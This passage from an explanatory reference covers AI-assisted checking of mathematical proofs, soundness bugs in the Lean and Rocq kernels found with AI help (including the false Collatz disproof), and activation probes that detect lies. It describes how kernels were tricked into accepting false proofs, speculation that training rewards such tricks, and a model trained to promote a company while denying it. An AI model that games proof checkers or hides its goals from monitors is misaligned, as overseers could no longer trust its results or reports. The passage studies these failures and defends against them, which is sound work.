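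On solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, a single judgment from this model could not meet even a 10% cap on false alarms. The researchers got better results by asking for 16 independent judgments of each solution and rejecting it if enough were negative. With false alarms capped at 5%, this method caught 38.4% of the invalid solutions.

Increasing the number of votes to 64 didn't help. More votes give a more exact estimate of how often the model rejects a solution, but they don't make it better at noticing a flaw it usually overlooks.

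### Finding an error and validating one

Nie and colleagues' system, OSVERIFY, replaces the single question with two. One is what might be wrong with the solution, and the other is whether a particular suspected error is real and serious. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. Two rounds of this produce up to seven nested texts: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters.
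2. For each text, the model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It always has the problem and the full solution available, so it can see what a passage depends on.
3. The software merges identical suggestions.
4. The model then considers each proposed error separately and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error.
5. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any one error received. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software rejects the solution.

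The search in step 2 can err toward flagging too much, because step 4 removes most of the false alarms and harmless slips. One confirmed error is enough to reject a proof, since a single broken step can invalidate it.

An example from one of Nie and colleagues' test sets shows why checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution assumed that every cut must then run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. This is false. If a square is cut in half horizontally and only the bottom half is then cut vertically, no three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway up. Checking this counterexample takes a minute, but finding the flaw means picking out the one false claim in a long argument. Expert annotators had labelled the solution valid. Nie and colleagues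 changed the labels of this solution and four others, out of 200, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

The mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that he can verify a specific counterexample to a lemma in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

Nie and colleagues tried to measure the difference on research-level problems. The model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged named errors. But these figures come from different items with different labels. People labelled the solutions as valid or invalid, while a stronger AI model, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial. The second figure also excludes any error that the search failed to propose. The comparison therefore supports the claim that validating is easier than finding, but it doesn't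 show how much the whole system gains.

The catch rates for complete solutions are better evidence, because they include errors that the search missed. With false alarms capped at 5%, they were:

| Test set | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100: 108 solutions to competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify: 200 solutions to competition problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
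| FirstProof-Eval: 94 solutions to research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

For the last column, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model that validates errors, using 1,687 examples of proposed errors that did or did not justify rejection. OSVERIFY also beat voting when both were given the same amount of computing, so its heavy use of computing doesn't explain its advantage.

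These figures look somewhat better than they should because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test solutions. In a fairer test, they set the threshold in advance, using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVERIFY then caught 45 of 58 invalid solutions and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting caught none of the invalid solutions, because the model had unanimously rejected at least two of the 100 valid solutions, so even a unanimous vote was not reliable enough to reject a solution.

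The 89.6% for the trained validator is more doubtful. All the valid solutions in Putnam100 are official ones, and AI models wrote all the invalid ones, so a verifier could separate them partly by style instead of by finding errors. If the Putnam solutions used for training were split the same way, the validator could have learned this shortcut. That could explain why training raised the catch rate by 19 points on Putnam100 but by only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, and slightly lowered it on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote every solution. Another possible explanation is that the validator was trained on Putnam problems in particular. Nie and colleagues also think that, even before training, it was confirming nearly everything the search could find on Hard2Verify.

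### Expert reviews per valid proof

Suppose experts read every solution that the verifier passes. If p is the share of all solutions that are valid, the average number of reviews for each valid solution kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − catch rate) / (p(1 − false alarm rate)).

The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid solutions experts have to read along with it.

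For example, suppose 100 of 2,000 solutions (5%) are valid. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a catch rate of 70.4%, OSVERIFY passes 95 valid solutions and about 562 of the 1,900 invalid ones. Experts then read about 657 solutions to find 95 valid ones, or about 6.9 per valid solution. At the other Putnam100 catch rates, they would read 13.3 per valid solution with voting and 3.1 with the trained validator, compared with 20 with no filter. At OSVERIFY's catch rate of 58.0% on research problems, they would read 9.4.

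When flaws are rare, as in the example near the start of this reference, the false alarm rate largely determines whether a flag is worth investigating. Here valid solutions are rare, so the catch rate matters most. Eliminating OSVERIFY's false alarms would reduce the number of reviews needed only from 6.9 to 6.6.

But the formula leaves out another harm from false alarms. Five of the 100 valid proofs never reach an expert, and losing one that settles a famous problem could be much worse than some extra reading. The formula also gives every review equal weight, though the invalid proofs that get past the filter probably have the subtlest errors and may take the longest to review.

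### Rewriting a proof as separate blocks

OSVERIFY does not change a proof's wording, but Barkallah and colleagues rewrite the proof to give it some of the precision and modularity of a formal one. They call this method pseudo-formalization.

A language model first turns the proof into blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The rewritten proof records which blocks rely on which others, and these links must not form a circle. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.

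Next, the model checks each block in a separate query. The query includes the block's premises and the conclusions of any other blocks it uses, and the model checks whether the argument works if those conclusions are true. This keeps each check short even when the proof is long, which helps because language models tend to do worse with longer inputs. In the Olympiad example, the block contained the exact earlier result, that the set could not contain both d and −d, so the model could detect that the next step claimed more. In a final query, the model judges which of the reported errors matter. The whole process can run several times, and one flagged error in any run counts against the proof.

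On Hard2Verify, with eight runs, pseudo-formalization and a direct check both caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. The rewriting itself helped, since the model did better on the rewritten proof than on the original even when it judged the whole proof at once.

Research papers were much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the authors had later corrected. Pseudo-formalization found more of these errors than the direct check, but after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40%. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these objections may have been right. The test was lenient in that it counted an error as found if the verifier named the right lemma, even for the wrong reason.

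A smaller test required the checker to identify the actual errors in a proof. It used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians acting as referees had found 24 errors. With a stronger model, GPT-5.5, one run of pseudo-formalization caught 66% of the errors and the direct check caught 54%, a difference of only about three errors. Their precision was almost the same (77% and 76%). More runs raised the share caught by pseudo-formalization to 71% but barely changed the share caught by the direct check. The researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so real submissions may be harder to judge.

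A model that rewrites a proof may quietly repair a flaw or introduce a new one, a risk that OSVERIFY avoids. The two methods can also be combined. When Nie and colleagues added their separate validation step to pseudo-formalization on Hard2Verify, the catch rate rose from 89.6% to 94.4% with false alarms capped at 5%, and from zero to 92.6% with no false alarms allowed.

None of these experiments timed mathematicians on the same proofs, so they don't show whether careful experts would have found more errors than the software. But the changed labels in Hard2Verify show that experts can miss a false step even when their job is to check every step.

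### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also used OSVERIFY with frontier models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In each one, OSVERIFY found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes.

The main conclusions of all 11 papers survived revision, so these errors were less serious than the sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawals. They still mattered, because some statements and proofs were wrong as written, and other mathematicians might have relied on them. Nie and colleagues call the mistakes nontrivial but don't list them, so readers can't judge how serious each one was. All 11 papers had a confirmed mistake, but Nie and colleagues don't report how many of the system's objections the experts rejected, so readers can't calculate its precision.

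The system also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI tools had missed the mistake. This case is not independent evidence, because Shurui Liu co-wrote both the proof and the paper on OSVERIFY.

### Errors in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues had already divided the work in a similar way to check published AI research. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, and a second copy rechecked each one and discarded false alarms. The experts who confirmed 83.2% of the 316 flags they examined were Bianchi and colleagues themselves, who had also built the checker.

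Some of the confirmed mistakes would be hard to notice without specialised knowledge. One paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs, but it had about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

The checker's 60% catch rate on planted errors allows a rough estimate of how many errors it missed, which the 83.2% precision doesn't measure. The checker found 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 papers, or about 4.4 per paper. If it also catches 60% of natural errors, those papers contain about 7.3 mistakes each, and it missed nearly three per paper. It missed more than that if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, which they may be, since the authors' checks and peer review had already failed to catch them.

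The catch rate also varied by type. It was 66.7% for planted errors in mathematics and formulas, but 55.9% for those in the text.

The checker was less reliable at judging which errors mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the human experts judged 86 potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The checker had rated 24 of those 86 as minor, so a reader who looked only at the flags marked as serious would have missed more than a quarter of them.

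Bianchi and colleagues also ran the checker on 2,500 papers and report that errors are becoming more common. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the checker flagged an average of 3.8 possible errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Nobody confirmed most of these flags, so the increase reflects more errors only if the checker was about equally accurate on old and new papers. Longer papers don't fully explain the increase, since the number of flags also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

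### Large-scale claims about mathematics papers

Some recent projects claim to have found errors in mathematics papers on a much larger scale, but people have confirmed few of these errors.

For *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) ran an automated system on papers from the preprint server arXiv and reports error rates of 3.6% to 13.6%, depending on the field. The field totals add up to about 4,900 errors in 49,000 papers, but the abstract refers to over 37,000 papers and the conclusion to over 65,000. The error rate for category theory is also given as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others. Rivin mentions errors in his own papers but reports no confirmation by other authors or outside experts.

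The system's reasoning is also unreliable. It reported errors in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but for four of them it concluded that both Euler and its own answer were wrong. In one of those cases, its counterexample was a sum of powers of x with the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, which it described as having "unbounded gaps", although the gaps are never larger than 2. Euler may still have made a mistake, but this explanation doesn't show that he did. Rivin's totals are best treated as counts of suspected errors.

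A search for counterexamples is more convincing in principle, because a counterexample can be checked. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes such a search by the evaluation project MathArena. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 656 arXiv papers and tried to refute them. It reported major errors, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, in 39 papers (about 6%), and minor errors with simple repairs in about 30%. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified", but doesn't say who or what verified it.

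In 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5%, but that is only two papers, so the exact rate is very uncertain. The share of papers with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is less likely to be due to chance. Gehrunger thinks authors are probably running AI checks and fixing what they find before posting. He also suggests that more of the recent papers may be partly AI-written, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in them.

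The largest collection comes from Google DeepMind, which has used AI to translate about 28,000 papers into a formal language. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that 1,109 of the records are labelled as having a falsified key result. According to the project's documentation, a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong. If the AI left out an assumption when it translated a theorem, the formal version could be false while the original is true. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* site says that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers. According to 新智元, the records are marked as reviewed by AI agents, and the original authors have not yet been contacted.

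Castillo-Ramirez's own experiment was much smaller, but he confirmed every error himself. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knew. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, and some were counterexamples to published theorems. One was in a paper he had co-written, where a proof described certain functions incorrectly, although the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

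## Checking formal proofs, and the faults found in proof checkers

People, and increasingly AI models, write formal proofs with software called a proof assistant, which also checks every step. The most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Older ones include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq).

Proof assistants come closer than any other verifier to certifying that an argument contains no errors. But in 2026, people using AI models found ways to make both Lean and Rocq accept proofs of false statements.

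### How a kernel checks a proof

In Lean's core language, every statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To check a proof, Lean works out its type and compares that type with the statement.

Here is a complete example:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R :=
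  fun p => g (f p)
```

The first line assumes a proof f that P implies Q and a proof g that Q implies R, and claims that P implies R. For instance, P could be "n is divisible by 4", Q "n is even" and R "n² is even". The second line is the proof, and the check goes as follows:

1. p is a proof of P, and f accepts proofs of P, so f p is a proof of Q.
2. g accepts proofs of Q, so g (f p) is a proof of R.
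3. The whole function therefore turns a proof of P into a proof of R, as the statement requires.

If someone wrote f (g p) instead, the check would fail, because g needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

People usually write proofs as short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean expands these into the core language. A small program called the kernel then checks the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. A buggy tactic or a wild guess from an AI model does no harm as long as the kernel rejects every invalid proof.

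Anyone who relies on a theorem therefore has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement. Axioms are claims that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept, and a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If the author left a gap in the proof, it appears in that list as an extra axiom.

The length of the proof hardly matters, because the kernel applies the same rules to every step. But the kernel also rejects sound arguments that leave anything out. It would reject nearly every correct proof written in ordinary mathematical prose, so someone has to translate the proof into a formal language first.

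### Proofs too long to read

AI models now do much of that translation. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and she and several colleagues soon solved the problem in 24 dimensions. The start-up Math, Inc. gave its AI system only the 24-dimensional paper. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean, which have since passed checking.

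Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months of intensive work to find a critical gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

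Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. A tool called comparator confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted it.

The proof contains 29,511 theorems, and a reader can ignore the meaning of nearly all of them. An intermediate theorem may differ slightly from what an agent intended, but if the agent proved it and the final theorem follows, the final theorem is still true. The final statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check that it is the intended one in about a minute.

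Formal checking can settle doubts that a proof's author cannot. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his theorems because he still had "small lingering doubts" about the proof. They confirmed the proof with only minor corrections. According to slides by Lean's developers, the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

### An error in a 2006 physics paper

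Formalization can also expose errors that experts have missed. The two Higgs doublet model is a popular extension of the standard theory of particle physics. It makes physical sense only if its potential energy is stable, meaning it cannot fall below some fixed level. In 2006, Maniatis and three colleagues published a condition for stability, and their paper became a standard reference.

In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a result from an earlier paper to a library of physics in Lean. He chose the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error, but he found that its main theorem was false.

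The potential has the form

V = r·A(k) + r²·B(k),

where r is the overall size of the two fields and can be any number from zero up, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how the fields relate to each other. A and B depend on the details of the model.

Suppose k is fixed and only r changes. If B(k) is positive, V has a lowest value, which is −A(k)²/(4B(k)) when A(k) is negative and zero otherwise. If B(k) is zero, V has a lowest value only when A(k) is not negative. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential V is stable exactly when it has a lowest value for each fixed k.

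But the test guarantees only that each k has its own floor, whereas stability requires a single floor that works for every k. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, A(k) = k₂ and B(k) = (1 − k₁)². B is zero only at k = (1, 0, 0), where A is zero too, so every k passes the test. At k = (cos t, −sin t, 0), for a small angle t, the lowest value of V is about −1/t², which is −100 when t is 0.1 and −10,000 when t is 0.01. The floor drops without limit as t shrinks, so the potential is unstable.

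A reader can easily confuse "every k has a floor" with "one floor works for every k" because they sound alike in prose. In Lean they are different statements, and the kernel will not accept a step from one to the other without a proof.

Much of the 2006 paper still holds. A stable potential must pass its test, though passing does not guarantee stability. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the B part of the formula, for which the paper's conclusions are still correct. Tooby-Smith does not expect the error to do much damage to later work. He also proved a corrected condition, which requires a single number c such that, for every k, B(k) ≥ 0 and, if A(k) < 0, A(k)² ≤ 4c·B(k).

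To Tooby-Smith's knowledge, this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has found in a physics paper. He worries that there are many more, because it turned up in one of the first papers anyone tried to formalize, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many. It is also weak evidence that physicists could not have found the error themselves, since people who cite a standard result rarely have a reason to recheck it. Tooby-Smith wrote the formal version without much help from AI, and anyone comfortable with algebra can confirm the counterexample by hand.

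### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem for Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and forgot to require that a, b and c be positive. The statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI model could then "disprove" the theorem with a valid proof that every kernel should accept. A similar mistake can make the formal version of a famous open problem trivial to solve.

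Mistakes of this kind have affected problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Asher (2026) started a discussion among Lean users, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, in which Ralf Stephan points to wrongly stated entries in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. He blames assumptions that Erdős did not write down.

In a Google DeepMind project, people graded an AI system's written solutions to Erdős problems and judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 to be technically correct. In a discussion of the project, Kevin Barreto writes that his proposal to formalize the solutions automatically failed because of the effort needed to verify the formal statements. Joseph Myers argues that formalization could still have helped separate the flawed solutions from the technically correct ones. It would have helped much less in deciding whether a technically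 correct solution had proved anything interesting.

The same gap appears in software for compressing files. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the output size limit is large enough. A tester later found two bugs, which readers discuss in Hacker News' *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. One let an attacker stop the program from working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs, whose correctness was assumed in the proof.

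The proof was correct, but the theorem covers only files made by the program's own compressor. A decompressor could satisfy the theorem and still mishandle a malicious file made by someone else.

Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that is the right statement. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, lists this among the assumptions that remain after checking. The decision is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, but much harder for a theorem whose statement relies on pages of specialised definitions, since an error in any of them could change its meaning.

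### Faults in Rocq's kernel

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Even one is serious, because in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

In 2026, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in Rocq's kernel. Two public security advisories describe faults of this kind, both fixed in version 9.2.0. They concern recursion, in which a function calls itself. Proofs by induction work this way, with each call handling a smaller case until none is left. The kernel must check that the cases do get smaller, because otherwise someone could prove any statement by citing the proof they were still writing.

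VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a fault involving groups of functions that call one another. For part of its test, the kernel examined only each function's calls to itself, so it missed cases that grew in calls between functions. NVD's *CVE-2026-72705* describes a second fault, in which a function could pass itself to another function, which then called it on a case that was not smaller. Rocq's list of assumptions showed nothing unusual for this second fault because the false proof needed no extra axioms.

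### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's most public failure came in July. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the proof depended on no axioms and also passed nanoda, another Lean proof checker. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

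*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the way the kernel converts certain nested data type definitions into simpler ones before checking them. The conversion dropped any part of a definition that the simpler version didn't need, before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression in that part could be used to prove anything.

Nobody could have triggered the fault by accident in ordinary Lean code, because the software that translates that code into the core language catches the invalid expression. Kumar's proof used Lean's programming features to send the definition straight to the kernel.

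Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped. But it lacked an unrelated check, and the invalid expression was of exactly the kind that this fault let through. Jeremy Chen had found the fault independently, and it was fixed about a week before the report on Lean's kernel, so the disproof passed only an outdated version of nanoda.

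Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that both faults came to light in the same month because models had just become good enough to find them.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct faults, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. This is right about accidental errors. If each kernel accepted one invalid proof in a million by chance, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only one in a trillion. Those odds don't apply when someone is deliberately searching for faults, because a person or model that knows of one in each kernel can build a single proof that exploits both.

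### What a second kernel catches

The Collatz fault was one of several that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a fix on 22 July for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. This fault did not affect comparator, because comparator exports an untrusted proof as plain data and checks that data separately. However, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the Collatz exploit did get past comparator.

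In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a false proof, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes. Nanoda would have caught two of them:

| What went wrong in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| The kernel skipped part of some nested definitions (Collatz, July) | Yes, in an older version with a separate fault |
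| The kernel's answer to a question could depend on which questions came before it | No |
| The kernel misclassified some malformed expressions instead of rejecting them | Yes |
| A memory counter could overflow on computers with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second kernel, because nanoda accepted the same bogus proof even though its code was written separately. Lean's developers believe another checker, lean4lean, does not have this fault, but it did share the Collatz fault because its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel. In July, someone who ran all three checkers with an old copy of nanoda might still have been fooled.

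All three August faults required a deliberately constructed input, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). They are therefore very unlikely to have affected the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude finished four days before the fixes came out. The proof is public, so anyone can check it with a newer kernel.

Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more kernels. By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Running several of them takes little computation. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs about one.

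The arena also tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all of them, while several other checkers accept at least one. However, the test can include only known tricks for fooling a checker.

### What the axiom list catches

In September, the list of axioms did expose a false proof. The security company Trail of Bits, experimenting with GPT-5.6, found a text-handling function whose logical definition and compiled code gave different answers for an extremely large input. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how the company used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines.

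The false proof relied on an optional shortcut in Lean, not on a fault in the kernel. The shortcut runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel check each step. This is useful for long calculations, but it means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean records that trust as an additional axiom, so anyone who listed the axioms behind the false proof would have seen a fourth entry beside the standard three.

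Listing the axioms a proof assumes takes seconds and catches gaps and shortcuts like this one. But the list is only as reliable as the kernel that checked the proof, so it could not have caught the Collatz disproof, in which a faulty kernel had accepted an invalid step.

### Verified checkers and other proof assistants

A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the kernel itself is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker written in Lean, so that people can use Lean to prove theorems about it. The checker can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro proved only parts of it correct. Nested data types, where the Collatz fault lay, are among the last areas still to be formalized. The July case therefore shows that the unverified part of a partly verified checker can contain the same faults as any other program, not that verification fails.

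Even a complete proof about a kernel's logic would not normally cover the software and hardware the kernel runs on, so those would still have to be trusted. The memory fault in August, for example, was in Lean's runtime. The other program that checks the proof would also have to be trusted. Still, an attacker would have far fewer places to look for a fault.

Lean's developers have meanwhile changed the existing kernel so that it checks the rules it generates for reasoning about a new data type, instead of accepting them unchecked.

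People can also repeat a proof in a different proof assistant. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, and credited Claude Fable with work that led to it. Lean checks appeared the same day, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes an independent verification in Isabelle. Isabelle's logic and kernel differ from Lean's, so the two are unlikely to share a fault. A second team also has to write its own statement of the theorem, which gives some protection against stating the wrong one.

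This was practical because the counterexample is a single explicit formula. Repeating 13 million lines of Lean in Isabelle would be a much larger job. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

### Whether people can spot a false proof

Two kernels accepted the Collatz disproof, but people who examined it could tell that it was cheating. A disproof of such a famous conjecture was bound to attract scrutiny, and Kumar wasn't trying very hard to hide the trick. He published the disproof partly to publicise his company, which uses Candle, a verified checker he had helped to write.

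A more determined attempt might go undetected for longer. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will fool experts within a year. The proof counts only if it passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover.

Max is betting that it will happen, because AI developers use Lean to train their models and training tends to reward any trick that gets a proof accepted. Thomas also expects more faults in Lean, but thinks exploits are fragile. Programmers can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that works on the kernel will probably look wrong in at least one of them. For example, when someone writes the invalid definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the kernel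 is involved.

Thomas's argument is persuasive for short proofs, but he concedes that an exploit buried in a huge one would be "a completely different story". A proof's length doesn't affect whether a sound kernel checks it correctly, but it makes it much harder for people to find where a faulty kernel went wrong. De Moura told users in July that such exploits are "going to keep happening".

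## Detecting lies from a model's internal activity

A lie by an AI model may leave no evidence in the text, unlike a false step in a proof, which is on the page even if nobody notices it. Suppose two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal of promoting a certain company, and only one of them has that goal. Even an expert could not tell from the text which model is lying.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny doing so. They compared its denials with those of a model that had a different secret. Their verifier, which used the models' internal activity instead of their words, had an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 3%.

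People who can do more than read the denial have other ways to detect the lie. When the researchers asked the Bird Labs model about chips, it recommended the company 158 times out of 159, so anyone who thought to ask would soon have become suspicious. The model also stated its goal almost every time in the reasoning it wrote before answering. But written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

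### How a probe reads activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer uses them as its input. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Hollinsworth and colleagues modified, has 64 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers.

The simplest activation probe, a linear probe, reads one list, h₁ to h₅₁₂₀, and calculates a weighted sum:

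s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀ + b

The logistic function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For example, suppose there were only three activations, 0.5, 1 and 2, with weights of 2, −1 and 1, and b was −1. Then s = 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights and b so that p is high for lies and low for honest answers. The language model stays unchanged. A linear probe can work well only if lies tend to shift the activations in a similar direction.

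One common way to train a linear probe pairs the same sentence with opposite instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model is told to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The software then supplies a sentence such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's answer. It leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn from whether the finished sentence is true. Only the instruction differs, so the probe should learn to detect an intention to deceive.

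Hollinsworth and colleagues' most elaborate design, the axial probe, reads activations from six layers at every token of the final question and answer. It compresses each list of activations to 256 numbers. A small network then combines each token's numbers with those of earlier tokens, combines the results across layers, and repeats both steps three more times. For Qwen3.6-27B, this probe has 7.6 million parameters, while a set of six linear probes, one per layer, has about 31,000. Another design ignores token order and uses the average of the tokens' activations and how the activations vary together.

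In many of the tests, the researchers also added a question after the model's answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" They recorded the probe's score with "Yes" filled in as the reply, then with "No", and subtracted one score from the other. This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic.

### What counts as a lie

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, even if they happen to be true. This excludes a true statement that the model believes but chooses in order to mislead.

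The difficult part of both definitions is belief. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may produce the sentence without any belief about the sky. Neither would be a lie, so if the researchers label the statement as one, a perfect lie detector will appear to fail.

This problem affects real tests. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One model that was supposed to have secretly concluded its user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time on tasks where the user's gender mattered.

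Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- **Evidence in the context.** If a tool has just reported that a file is missing and the model tells the user that the file is there, the conversation itself shows that the model had reason to know better.
- **Answers given without pressure.** The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if it always gave the same answer. They then added a hint that favoured a different answer. If the model switched, they treated its new answer as contrary to its belief.
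- **Belief instilled by training.** If a model could have done well in training only by absorbing a fact, the researchers assume it believes that fact. They apply this to the Bird Labs goal.

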